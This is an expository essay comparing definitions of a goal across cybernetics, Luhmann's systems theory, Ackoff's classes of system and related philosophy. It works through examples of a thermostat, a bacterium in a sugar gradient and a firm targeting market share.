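# What counts as a goal in systems theory and in decision theory

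## What a definition of a goal must settle

*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014), a study of how robots might acquire goals of their own, starts from the dictionary definition of a goal as an aim or desired result of someone's ambition or effort. Under this definition, a goal requires someone who desires the result. But engineers, biologists and sociologists also use the word for devices, cells and companies, where it is much less clear who that is.

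Systems theory and decision theory have both tried to define a goal precisely. Systems theory is a family of approaches that study how a unit behaves in relation to its surroundings. One branch, cybernetics, goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 described control as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. Feedback means correcting behaviour by the measured gap between where things are and where they should be. Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options. Depending on the author, a goal is a state that a system steers towards, a difference between present and future, a ranking of outcomes, or a condition that a living thing must meet to stay alive.

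In 1968 the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann published a book on what purposes do in social systems (his word is *Zweck*, translated as "purpose" or "end"). According to Renate Mayntz's review, *Zweckbegriff und Systemrationalität*, he started from a problem in classical organisation theory. The traditional concept of purpose came from thinking about a single action, and theorists had applied it unchanged to entire organisations. Much of the later disagreement also involves extending a concept that works tolerably well for one person doing one thing to cover something else.

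### Three cases

Suppose someone has set the thermostat in an office building to 20 °C, with a tolerance of two degrees either way. The goal could be a room between 18 and 22 degrees, or it could be comfortable office workers, since nobody cares about the number itself. One could also insist that the thermostat has no goal and that only the person who set it has one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example while working out what it means to be in control of anything, and takes the middle position that the heating system has goals, but that a human outside it set all of them. People still naturally say that the thermostat is "trying to get the room up to 20".

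The second case is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a roughly random new direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so on average it drifts towards more sugar. Its goal might be the sugar, the richest spot in the dish, a higher concentration than a moment ago, or growth and division. The bacterium has no map showing the richest spot. It also climbs gradients of some compounds it cannot digest, which makes food a less obvious answer.

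A firm's goal can be unclear even when the firm has written it down. *Zwecke* (Kühl 2010), a short paper on purposes in organisations, gives as a typical example the announcement "we are raising our market share in Bosnia from 7 to 8.5 percent". This leaves open whether the goal is a share of 8.5 percent or a gain of 1.5 points. It may be neither, if the directors care about market share only as a means to profit. Kühl also points out that some announcements serve mainly to win acceptance outside the firm, since managers who did not profess profit maximisation would soon have trouble with their shareholders. And a sales representative in Sarajevo who does most of the work may care only about her bonus.

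### The working vocabulary

A *system* is whatever one marks off as a unit, and its *environment* is everything outside the boundary. In Luhmann's theory, every system has a different environment, because each leaves out something different (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito 2021, *Unlocking Luhmann*). Whether a system contains a goal can depend on where the boundary is drawn. A boundary around the thermostat on the office wall encloses a sensor and a switch. A wider one includes the boiler and the room, and a still wider one includes the person who chose 20 degrees. Chin and colleagues mention the Apollo programme as a case where no clear boundary can be drawn, because the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was also part of the system that achieved it.

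A *state* is the condition of a system, or of the world, at one moment. A *path* is the series of states it passes through. If one firm's market share rises from 7 percent to 8.5 percent and another's falls from 10 percent to 8.5 percent, the two firms reach the same market-share state by different paths.

A *preference* ranks one option above another. Some theorists treat it as an attitude in the chooser's mind, others as a pattern in what the chooser picks. Rankings have no built-in end point, since a manager who prefers 8.5 percent to 7 will presumably prefer 9 to 8.5. But they can easily express trade-offs, as when she prefers 8 percent with a healthy margin to 8.5 percent at a loss. Decision theorists represent such rankings with utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes.

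A *final* goal is something someone wants for its own sake (Chin and colleagues call it terminal), and an *instrumental* goal is something someone wants as a means to something else. Market share is normally instrumental. A goal can change from one kind to the other without anyone deciding that it should. Kühl describes how universities once treated outside grants as a way to pay for expensive research, but now treat winning a grant as a sign of excellence in itself, before there are any results. Both definitions use the word "want", so they fit the bacterium badly unless one has already decided that it wants something.

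People confuse goals with *functions* more often than with any other concept. The function of a part or an activity is what it contributes to a system, whether or not anyone aims at that contribution. (Luhmann's usage is narrower. According to Mayntz, he ties functions to the problems a system has in continuing to exist.) Goals can have functions too. Kühl, following Luhmann, compares purposes to a horse's blinkers. A company that has decided to lead the market in hard disks need not think about the market for screens. Narrowing the company's attention is a function of this purpose, not the purpose itself, and the board may never have thought of it.

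*Self-maintenance* is activity by which a system keeps up the conditions for its own continued existence. Examples are a bacterium swimming to where it can feed and a business paying its creditors on time. A thermostat keeps the room warm but does nothing to keep itself in repair. *Autopoiesis*, a term the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana coined for living things, further requires that the system use its existing components to produce its own components, as a cell does when its enzymes make more enzymes. A firm buys its machines and hires its staff, so it seems not to qualify. Luhmann thought that social systems do qualify, because he took their components to be communications, which arise from earlier communications and lead to others. On this view, people are part of a social system's environment.

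### Four questions on which definitions part

*Is a goal a state, a ranking or a change?* Chin and colleagues define it as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Rolf and Asada define it in almost the same way, but add that the agent must want the state as a result of its own action, so a sunny day can be a wish but not a goal. They refer to a set of equivalent states because most features of the world don't affect whether a goal is met. If the goal is to have a robot's hand in a certain position, the room can be any temperature.

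They also conclude that general improvement is not a goal in the narrow sense, because it specifies no value at which one has finished. Taken strictly, this rules out "more sugar than a moment ago". A decision theorist may find that odd, since "more is better" is a perfectly good ranking. The example of the firm raises a different difficulty. If the goal is a market share of 8.5 percent, then the firm that slumped from 10 percent has reached it, but most people would say that a goal of *raising* market share is about the change in share.

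The options may be more alike than they look. Rolf and Asada claim to prove that one can rewrite any reward function (a numerical score for an action taken in a given situation) in terms of the distance between a goal and the action's outcome, plus two correction terms, one depending only on the situation and the other only on the action. A sceptic could answer that if this is always possible, we cannot use the rewriting to identify which systems have goals.

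*Is the goal in the system or in the description?* A goal is observer-relative if a system has it only under a description that some observer chooses. Chin and colleagues are willing to say that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, because one can infer that goal from what mathematicians do, even though the field never set it for itself. They concede that such attributions may be rather subjective but consider them good enough for their purposes. Baraldi and colleagues report a broader claim from Luhmann's theory, that any statement about an autopoietic system's functions comes from an observer and is not part of how the system operates.

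A definition must settle whether a goal is in the system or in an observer's description of it. An engineer can open a thermostat and point to the set point, a physical setting against which the device compares each reading. The set point is certainly in the system, but it is less certain that it counts as a goal, and a bacterium has no such setting. The question matters when two competent observers assign different goals to the same thing. If the goal is in the system, at least one of them has made a mistake or left something out, but if it is in the description, they may only be describing the system differently.

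A definition of a goal must settle whether a social system can have a goal that none of its members holds. Suppose that every employee in the Bosnian office cares only about salary and the directors care only about their bonuses, but quarterly reviews and sales quotas still raise the firm's market share. Chin and colleagues would accept that the firm wants the higher share, because they treat wanting as a matter of how an entity functions and don't require inner experience. Luhmann argued that the older theorists, by equating the purpose of an action with the purpose of an organisation, had to explain *whose* purpose the organisation's purpose is. He thought they could not do so without a further theory of consensus or of power.

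Mayntz agrees with the complaint but argues that it also applies to Luhmann. Even after separating an organisation's purposes from those of individuals, one must still explain how the organisation's purposes arise, and she thinks this is impossible without looking at what individuals do. Her point is compatible with a goal arising from the actions of many people, as a compromise does, without being what any of them wanted.

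A definition of a goal must settle whether staying in existence counts as one. It clearly can for some systems, such as a small business that explicitly adopts the goal of remaining solvent and acts on it. The hard case is a system that survives without having adopted survival as a goal. Luhmann's 1968 book defines systems as identities that maintain themselves in a complex and changing environment by stabilising the difference between inside and outside. On that definition, anything that stops maintaining itself stops being a system, so every system maintains itself. One can conclude from this that survival is the most basic goal, or equally that it is only a precondition for having goals.

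Mayntz objects that Luhmann's method forces him to postulate a striving for survival, which badly needs explaining in the case of formal organisations. She also reports his argument that the problem of survival supplies no usable standard for decisions, and that setting a purpose puts the problem into a form people can decide about. For example, people deciding whether to hire ten more salespeople in Bosnia can at least argue from a goal like "reach 8.5 percent", while "stay in business" does not settle the question.

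### Two tests

However a definition answers these questions, it must allow a system to have a goal and miss it. Definitions that identify the goal with the state in which a system settles fail this requirement. If the boiler breaks in January and the office settles at 9 degrees, the thermostat's goal has not become 9 degrees. If the firm ends the year at 7.2 percent, it has fallen short of its goal, but these definitions imply that its goal was 7.2 percent.

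If a goal is defined to match whatever result occurs, it cannot be missed, and organisations sometimes set goals this way. Kühl cites the organisation theorist James G. March's observation that people often act first and then announce a goal to justify the steps they have already taken. One of his examples is a consulting project that grew out of a discussion about performance-related pay and ended with the official purpose of identifying training needs. Rolf and Asada allow for failure by requiring that a goal always be paired with some detection of what the action actually brought about, so that the goal and the outcome can differ.

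The test is harder to apply to the bacterium, because its swimming alone does not show whether its goal is food or a higher concentration of a compound. When it swims towards a compound that it cannot digest, it fails if its goal was food and succeeds if its goal was a higher concentration.

A definition should also separate a goal from a side effect. The boiler burns gas and dries the air every time it warms the office, the bacterium uses up the sugar around it, and the firm's price cuts may ruin a local competitor. Regularity does not distinguish a goal from a side effect, since the thermostat regularly raises the gas bill without having that as its goal. Foresight does not distinguish them either. The board may have foreseen the competitor's ruin, and Max Weber, whom Kühl cites on this point, held that acting rationally towards a purpose includes weighing unwanted side effects. Luhmann,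 as Mayntz presents him, locates the distinction in the act of setting the purpose, because the purpose justifies the means and their other effects, good or bad, are then disregarded.

Asking what a system would correct helps separate its goal from its other effects, though this works less well for the firm than for the thermostat. The thermostat would fire the boiler if the room cooled, but would do nothing if the gas bill fell while the room stayed at 20 degrees. The firm's directors would also step in if the Bosnian campaign ran over budget, although nobody would say that keeping to the budget was the campaign's purpose.

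## Goals as states that a system steers towards

The practice of identifying a system's goal by what the system would correct comes from wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then published a short paper that treated animals and machines in the same terms.

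Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a "final condition" in which the object has reached a particular relation (a "correlation") to something else in space or time. For a target-seeking torpedo, the final condition is contact with the ship. Only active behaviour, for which the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the air supplies the energy. They also deny that all machines are purposeful. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock itself is not purposeful, because the movement of its hands has no final condition.

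The torpedo, unlike the clock, has negative feedback, meaning that its margin of error with respect to the goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the old word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. They accept that some purposeful behaviour runs without correction. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is too quick for nerve impulses from the eye to adjust it, although the snake still needs a signal from the frog before it strikes.

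This account explains how a system can steer towards a future state without that state causing its present behaviour. The torpedo turns left because its current heading is wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause that comes after its effect.

### The thermostat loop in numbers

Feedback devices are far older than the theory. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which kept the water in a vessel at a constant level much as a modern toilet cistern does. The office thermostat from the previous section works on the same principle. Its reference value is 20 °C and its tolerance is two degrees. The error is the reference value minus the room temperature. The boiler comes on when the error reaches +2 and goes off when it reaches −2. Suppose the room gains one degree every ten minutes with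 the boiler on and loses one degree every twenty minutes with it off, and the office starts the day at 17 °C.

| Time | Room temperature | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 17 °C | +3 | boiler comes on |
| 8:30 | 20 °C | 0 | boiler stays on |
| 8:50 | 22 °C | −2 | boiler goes off |
| 9:30 | 20 °C | 0 | boiler stays off |
| 10:10 | 18 °C | +2 | boiler comes on |

Now someone opens a window, which doubles the rate at which the room loses heat. With the boiler running, the room gains only half a degree every ten minutes, so warming from 18 to 22 degrees takes eighty minutes instead of forty. The room still reaches 22 because the boiler stays on until it does. The thermostat can do this without detecting the window because it responds to the error, which reflects every disturbance, whatever its source.

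The system can also fail to reach its goal, since the reference value stays at 20 even if the boiler breaks. The feedback itself can cause failure too. If somebody wires the switch backwards, so that warmth turns the boiler on, every correction makes the error larger. A correctly wired loop can also fail if its corrections are too strong or too late. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a machine that overshoots a moving light, by more each time, with patients who have a diseased cerebellum. When asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient swings the hand back and forth in widening arcs until the water spills.

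"Final condition" doesn't quite fit the thermostat, because the room's temperature keeps rising and falling between 18 and 22 degrees for as long as the heating works. The goal has to be either a range of temperatures or a condition that the loop keeps restoring.

### Limits, disturbances and starting points

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called certain quantities in an organism, such as body temperature and blood sugar, its essential variables. The animal is in danger if any of them leaves a certain range, so survival in effect determines the reference values. In Ashby's account, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within these ranges.

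Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system could do this without information about which way to correct. It had four connected units, each with a swinging needle and a switch with 25 positions. When a needle strayed too far, its unit's switch moved to another position, which changed the connections more or less at random. The switches stopped moving once a combination kept all four needles near the centre. A thermostat's correction depends on whether the temperature is too high or too low, whereas the homeostat's switches responded only to a needle being out of bounds.

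In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a definition of goal-directedness that did not depend on any particular mechanism. He called the property directive correlation. When an anti-aircraft gun tracks an aircraft, for example, the aircraft's course at one moment affects both where the aircraft is and where the gun points a little later. If the two match, the shell hits. The gun's aim is directively correlated with the aircraft's position, with respect to a hit, if the aim would also have changed as needed for a hit had the aircraft taken any other course within some range. The wider the range, the higher the degree of correlation. A gun bolted in place may hit an aircraft that happens to fly past, but its aim matches the aircraft's position for only one course.

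Directive correlation covers a gun that computes its aim once and fires, with no feedback in flight. It handles failures less well, because a gun that always shoots ten metres wide has no directive correlation with hits, even if its sights and motors are there to hit the target.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel put similar ideas in a form that many later writers have used. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) credits Sommerhoff and Nagel with identifying two marks of goal-directed behaviour. *Persistence* is returning to a path towards the goal after a deviation, and *plasticity* is finding such a path from many starting points. The office shows both, since it returns to 20 degrees after the window has been open and can reach that temperature from 17 degrees or from 25.

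There may also be many ways to reach a goal. In *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) treat different operations as equivalent if they produce the same outcome relative to a goal. They cite an experiment on an enzyme that the bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* build quite differently. Each version could replace the other in living cells without loss of function, at least under standard growth conditions. This is good evidence that the cell depends more on what the enzyme does than on how it is built. But this interchangeability can hardly define a goal, because the goal determines which operations count as equivalent.

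### Butterfield's formal version

Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, restates this kind of goal in terms of dynamical systems. He divides a system's possible detailed states into cells, which he calls macro-states, and marks one of them, C\*, as desired. For the office, C\* would contain every detailed state in which the room is between 18 and 22 degrees. The thermostat fits this description because the room stays in the same macro-state even though its exact temperature keeps changing.

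Control can then take two simple forms. In what Butterfield calls *conforming*, the dynamics send every macro-state to C\*. In *culling*, they leave C\* unchanged and send every other macro-state to a "rubbish" state. Conforming roughly describes a heating system, and culling roughly describes natural selection, where new individuals replace those that fail.

In Butterfield's most elaborate model, each individual's goal depends on its own history and that of its environment. The individual moves at random between macro-states until it reaches its current goal, and then stays there. Butterfield therefore calls a goal state an attractor, a state that the system does not leave once it has entered it. He admits that random wandering can hardly be called control, since nothing measures or reduces the distance to the goal, and says that rules for doing so could be added with more notation. Without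 them, the model describes Ashby's homeostat fairly well.

A state that a system never leaves is not necessarily its goal, since an office that has burned down also stays burned down. Butterfield avoids this problem by first marking the desired state and then requiring the system to remain in it, but his formalism therefore represents a goal that somebody has already picked out. Requiring the system to stay there forever is also too strong for real devices, which hold their state only against disturbances of a certain size.

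### Ackoff's classes of system

The management scientist Russell Ackoff thought that most of these examples had no goals. In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, Ackoff (1971) classifies systems by how much their behavior and its outcomes can vary.

A *state-maintaining* system reacts in one fixed way to each event, but its different reactions all produce the same state. Thermostats and compasses are examples. Ackoff grants that such a system has the *function* of maintaining its state, but it cannot choose and so cannot learn. A *goal-seeking* system can respond in different ways to the same event until it produces a particular outcome, which is its goal. Ackoff's example is an electronic rat in a maze that turns right when it hits a wall, tries the opposite direction if that fails, and goes back the way it came if that fails too. If it has a memory, it can do better on the next run.

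A *purposive* system has several goals with something in common, but circumstances determine which one it pursues. For example, a computer that can play both tic-tac-toe and checkers has the goal of winning either game, but an outside instruction determines which game it plays. Only a *purposeful* system, such as a human being, selects its ends as well as its means and can change its goal while conditions stay the same.

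The distinction between the thermostat and the rat seems less sharp than Ackoff needs it to be. The rat follows a rule, and if its last failed turn counts as part of its state, the rule fully determines its next move. The boiler's behaviour also depends on what happened before, since the table shows it on at 20 degrees in one row and off at 20 degrees in another. Ackoff himself builds a goal-seeking system out of two state-maintaining ones, a device that shuts the windows when the room gets cold and another that lights the furnace if the room is still cold a little later. Combining two state-maintaining devices can also produce a system that maintains no state. If one device turns the lights on when a room is dark and another turns them off at a brightness below what the lights provide, the lights flash on and off without end.

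### Choice and value

Ackoff and the psychologist Fred Emery expanded this scheme into a book, *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), which starts from mechanical concepts and derives function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness in turn. The book represents choice as a set of probabilities, and the basic measures already appear in the 1971 article. If P_i is the probability that a system takes course of action i, and E_ij is the probability that this course produces outcome j, then the system's *efficiency* for outcome j is the sum of P_i × E_ij over all the courses open to it.

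Suppose the firm that wants 8.5 percent of the Bosnian market cuts prices with probability 0.6 and advertises with probability 0.4. Price cuts reach the target half the time, and advertising reaches it a quarter of the time. The firm's efficiency is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. If it comes to rely on price cuts alone, its efficiency rises to 0.5, and Ackoff would say that it has learned, because nothing else has changed.

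Value needs a different measure, because a firm may fail to get what it most wants. Ackoff defines the *relative value* of an outcome as the probability that the system will produce it when it could have any of the alternatives for certain. Suppose the directors could be sure of getting either 8 percent at a healthy margin or 8.5 percent at a loss, and would choose the first nine times out of ten. The first then has a relative value of 0.9 and is the preferred outcome. The goal of a purposeful system is a preferred outcome, so Ackoff's theory, which starts from states, also ranks outcomes.

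Defining value by frequency of choice has the odd result that a machine can value an end it selects at random. Ackoff describes a machine with two goal-seeking parts and a controller that uses random numbers to switch one of them on. By his definition, the machine chooses both ends and means, and is therefore purposeful. If the controller picks one end 70 percent of the time, that end has a relative value of 0.7, just as if the machine mostly preferred it, although most people would say the machine was choosing at random.

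Ackoff's division of ends by time is more useful. A *goal* is a preferred outcome that the system can obtain within a specified period. An *objective* is unobtainable within that period but obtainable over a longer one. For a pupil whose goal is to pass this school year, graduating in a later year is an objective. An *ideal* is never obtainable, but a system can approach it without limit. Ackoff's example is observation free of error. Rolf and Asada excluded general improvement from goals because it has no end point. Ackoff's scheme can include it as the pursuit of an ideal through a series of achievable goals.

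### Taylor's clock

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definition. He argued that if a goal is only a final condition, then a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day has reached its goal, and a roulette wheel becomes purposeful when someone weights it. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that one must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the structure of the thing that acts.

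The full 1943 account can handle both examples. The wheel gets its energy from whoever spins it, so its behaviour is passive. The clock runs on its own spring, but nothing corrects its progress towards the breakdown. If someone stops it for an hour on New Year's Eve, it won't make up the lost time and still break at midnight.

Taylor's other objection is harder to answer. He thought that we cannot identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes. Suppose someone puts a hot lamp next to the office thermostat. The sensor reads 22 degrees, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold. If the thermostat's goal is whatever it corrects, its goal was a certain temperature at the sensor. We say the goal was a warm room because that is what we wanted from it. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept the narrower goal, and perhaps they should, but then a machine's goal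 under the feedback definition will often differ from what people ordinarily call its goal.

### Scheffler's cat

Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959). His example is a cat that crouches at an empty mouse hole, waiting for a mouse. Under the 1943 definition, the goal is a correlation between the cat and another object, and feedback consists of signals from the goal. The cat is plainly trying to catch a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to be correlated with or to receive signals from.

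A thermostat still has a goal when the boiler is broken, because its reference value is a setting inside the device and does not depend on anything outside. If the cat has an internal setting too, it could still have a mouse as its goal when there is no mouse. But a setting of 20 degrees is a quantity that a sensor reading can match, whereas the cat's setting would have to represent a mouse, and feedback does not explain how one thing comes to represent another.

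What the cat *would* do in other circumstances doesn't single out the mouse as its goal. It would pounce if a mouse came out, but it would probably also pounce on a vole or a ball of wool, and it might leave for a bowl of cream.

Taylor's own definition easily accounts for a cat waiting at an empty mouse hole. In his 1950 rejoinder, he proposed that behaviour is purposive if the agent desires some future object or state of affairs and believes, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the behaviour will help bring it about. The cat desires a mouse and falsely believes that waiting there will get it one. However, this definition excludes the torpedo and the thermostat, and it relies on desires and beliefs, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to do without. Their position seems to me less convincing for animals that hunt and wait.

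### A marble in a bowl

A marble dropped into a bowl rolls to the bottom. It returns there after a push (persistence) and gets there from any point on the side (plasticity). The bottom is also an attractor. Few people would say that the marble has a goal, so if it passes the tests for having one, the tests are incomplete.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because gravity supplies the energy, so the marble's behaviour is passive. This seems to be the wrong reason, because a marble with a small motor that always pushed it downhill would be no better a candidate for having a goal.

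Nagel came closer to the difference by requiring that the variables involved in the correction be independent of each other, apart from the way the system connects them. In the office, any room temperature can occur with the boiler on or off unless a thermostat links the two. In the bowl, the marble's position on the slope already fixes the force that pulls it back, so no link could be cut without changing the marble or the bowl. A thermostat can fail while the laws of physics still hold, but a marble can't fail in a comparable way. The condition does depend on how one describes the system, because changing the bowl's shape would change the link between position and force.

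Ackoff would presumably classify the marble, like the compass, as a state-maintaining system without a goal. Babcock and McShea hold that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that a ball in a bowl has a very small amount of it, a conclusion that other writers try to avoid.

### Guidance from an outside field

Babcock and McShea's reason is that the bowl guides the ball. In their approach, which they call field theory, a goal-directed thing always sits inside a larger physical structure, a field, that directs it. The field sends the thing back wherever it wanders, which explains both persistence and plasticity. Sea turtles find the beach where they hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. In an embryo, gradients of gene activity guide the cells within them. The bacterium in its sugar gradient fits this pattern better than the thermostat's, since it has no set level of sugar to compare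 with the present one.

Babcock and McShea's best example is the dung beetle, which has to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile before other beetles steal it. When researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, those beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines. An explanation limited to the beetle's nerves and muscles would leave out the night sky it steers by. Babcock and McShea still give the nerves and muscles a necessary role, on a level below the beetle, with the field that guides it on a level above.

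Babcock and McShea define fields very broadly. Caribou move towards places with fewer mosquitoes, which can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single animal, and Babcock and McShea count the whole mosquito population as a field. They even include wants and intentions, which are inside the animal but outside the part of it that they guide. They respond to the objection that this makes almost anything a field by arguing that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of the theory, classes it among non-normative views, which explain the ends of living beings without appeal to any standard of how things ought to go for them.

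Field theory helps with missing objects. If a storm has washed the beach away, the magnetic field is still there and the turtle still swims towards the place where the beach was. The theory has more trouble explaining why a thing has one goal and not another. Babcock and McShea say that the field is the turtle's only source of information about its route to the beach. But two turtles that hatched on different beaches can swim through the same water and magnetic field and head for different places. Each can use the field to detect where it is, but whatever makes one beach the target and not the other must be in the turtle.

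## Luhmann: goals as differences between present and future

The feedback accounts take the reference value as given. Somebody sets the thermostat to 20 °C, and the loop adjusts the heating to maintain that temperature. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons tried to explain where a social system's targets come from. In "An Outline of the Social System" (1961), he defines a goal as a directional change that tends to reduce the discrepancy between a system's needs and the environmental conditions that help or hinder it in meeting them.

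Suppose the firm with 7 percent of the Bosnian market has rented a warehouse in Sarajevo that pays for itself only at a market share of 8.5 percent. On Parsons's definition, the firm's goal is the movement from 7 towards 8.5 percent, and it exists only as long as the discrepancy does. If the landlord cut the rent enough for a 7 percent share to cover it, the goal would disappear, although the firm had not sold anything more.

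Parsons attributes four functions to every system of action: adaptation, goal attainment, integration and pattern maintenance. McGraw Hill's *Integrative Efforts*, a textbook summary of the scheme, describes goal attainment as a system's need to create and achieve goals, and pattern maintenance as its need to renew people's motivation and the cultural patterns that motivate them. The firm maintains a pattern when it keeps its sales staff believing in honest dealing, and pursues a goal when it tries to close the gap in Bosnia. A single sales meeting can do both, because Parsons draws these distinctions by function and doesn't treat social systems as concrete entities.

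The definition's weak point is the word "needs". An animal's needs are fairly easy to establish without knowing what it is trying to do, but the firm needs 8.5 percent only because it signed a lease, which it did because it already planned to grow. Luhmann, who had studied with Parsons at Harvard, kept the idea of a discrepancy but came to treat it as something the system sets for itself.

### What purposes do for a system

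Luhmann's 1968 book begins by asking what a system gains by setting a purpose, rather than which systems have purposes. Mayntz's review, *Zweckbegriff und Systemrationalität*, traces this question to the book's opening account of how philosophical views of purpose changed. Philosophers once believed that purposes could be true, so that a person with enough insight could recognise the right end of an action. As that belief faded, purposes became something that individuals merely happen to have, and rationality could no longer consist in recognising a meaning that was already there. Luhmann concluded that rationality consists first of all in reducing complexity, and that purposes make sense again as strategies for doing so.

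Complexity here means, roughly, how many things could happen or matter. A system is always less complex than its environment, and for Luhmann this difference is the boundary between them. A firm that responded to every possible customer, law, rival and product would have no boundary. Keeping the boundary is therefore the same as continuing to exist, and a firm does this by ignoring most of what it could attend to.

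To illustrate the problem, Kühl imagines an organisation that could collect donations to send free medicine to poor children, sell worried parents expensive vitamin cocktails that do nothing, represent self-employed window cleaners, or prepare the next mission to the moon. Even if it had the money and the will to do all of these, people would soon start arguing about which came first, and the organisation would have to narrow its choice. Luhmann compares this narrowing to a horse's blinkers. He also describes a screen on which an organisation sees a much simplified picture of its environment. The screen seems the better image for market share, because blinkers only remove distractions, while a figure like "7 percent" depends on somebody first deciding which products and buyers make up the market.

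Luhmann divides the simplification into two parts, a distinction that Mayntz calls astute. Thinking in causes and effects is already a simplification, because it means holding one thing fixed and asking about the rest. The sales director can fix an effect, such as a higher market share, and look for possible causes, such as price cuts, advertising or a second warehouse. Or she can fix a cause, such as a price cut, and look for its effects, which might include a higher share, thinner margins and a complaint to the competition authority.

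She has no purpose until she marks one effect as the justification for the cause. This second simplification concerns values, since the purpose sets aside other reasons for or against the price cut, such as thinner margins.

A purpose does not remove every objection to the means used to achieve it. Kühl points out that a maker of hydroelectric plants doesn't make bribery acceptable by announcing that it will conquer the Greek and Turkish markets. Although a purpose closes off other ends, he notes that it also gets people to look for more means than they would otherwise have considered. For example, when a sociology faculty decides to recruit the country's best graduates for its master's programme, its staff start inventing ways to attract them.

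### One value at a time

People pursuing a purpose set other values aside only for as long as they pursue it. The firm can cut prices in spring to gain market share, paying little attention to margins, and then repair its margins in autumn while letting its share slip. Luhmann calls this, without disapproval, the opportunistic realisation of values one after another. He contrasts it with acting on a fixed, transitive order of values, in which anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. He thought such an order had become implausible and that, in a complex world, people more or less have to serve their values in turn.

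The example does not quite prove the point. A decision theorist could reply that the directors have had one consistent ranking all along, in which an extra point of margin becomes more valuable as margins get thinner. On that reading, only the circumstances changed between spring and autumn. Luhmann's description fits better when nobody could have stated the ranking beforehand, which is probably common.

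Organisations face a difficulty here that individuals mostly avoid. If the Bosnian office changed its purpose every quarter, its suppliers and staff would lose track of what it was for. An organisation needs general, lasting purposes to keep its boundary stable, but it also needs the freedom to attend to different values at different times. Luhmann's solution, which Mayntz considers the best part of the book, is to turn purposes into programs.

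### Purposes as programs

In *Social Systems* (1984), Luhmann describes a program as a set of conditions under which behaviour counts as correct. He had already ranked this concept above both purposes and norms in 1968, which makes a purpose one way among others of specifying correct decisions in an organisation.

The idea relies on the term *decision premise*, which comes from Herbert Simon, the American theorist of administration, and means something taken for granted in a decision. Luhmann's examples in his late essay *Die Paradoxie des Entscheidens* ("The Paradox of Deciding") include given purposes, limits on the choice of means, role expectations, prescribed channels of communication, and the skills and attitudes of the people involved. When the sales representative in Sarajevo plans her Tuesday, the target of 8.5 percent is a premise. She decides which shops to visit without reconsidering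 whether the firm should be in Bosnia.

Luhmann can therefore attribute the purpose to the firm, because the firm's decisions presuppose it. One department sets the target, another works out the prices and a third hires the staff, and each builds on what the others have decided. The purpose can be the firm's even if the representative cares only about her bonus. This doesn't explain how the firm came to have this target, and Mayntz later challenged Luhmann on that point.

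Purposes are only a small part of what connects these decisions. Luhmann argues that every decision becomes a premise for others, whether or not anyone has stated it as a rule. If the firm gave one shop in Sarajevo a discount, the next shop to ask is asking for the same discount. Luhmann grants that people can add statements of goals to these decisions and use them to describe the organisation, but he denies that the goals are what keeps the decisions going.

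*Organization and Decision* (Luhmann, Baecker and Barrett 2018), first published in German in 2000, after Luhmann's death, has one chapter on decision premises in general and another on decision programs. Luhmann recognised two main kinds of program, goal programs and conditional programs. Only goal programs have a purpose as their standard. Conditional programs have the form "if this happens, do that".

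| | Conditional program | Goal program |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Refund any customer who complains within 30 days | Raise market share to 8.5 percent by December |
| What it fixes | A condition and the response to it | An effect |
| What it leaves open | How often the condition will occur | The choice of means |
| What makes a decision correct | The condition held at the time | The decision served the effect |
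| Direction in time | Back to something that has happened | Forward to something that has not |

A clerk who refunds a customer as the rule requires has decided correctly, even if the customer never comes back. Whether the clerk's superiors chose a good rule is a separate question. Luhmann thought that law depends on conditional programs for the same reason. A judge who applies a statute properly has not made a legal error just because the ruling has bad effects.

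Under a goal program, the sales director can do anything the firm hasn't ruled out, but she can't be sure her choice will work. She has to decide in March, and the effects that would show whether she chose well don't appear until December. If the firm misses its target because of a currency crisis in October, her decision may still have been right. Organisations therefore tend to judge such decisions by what someone could reasonably have expected. That standard is harder to apply and easier to dispute than a thirty-day limit.

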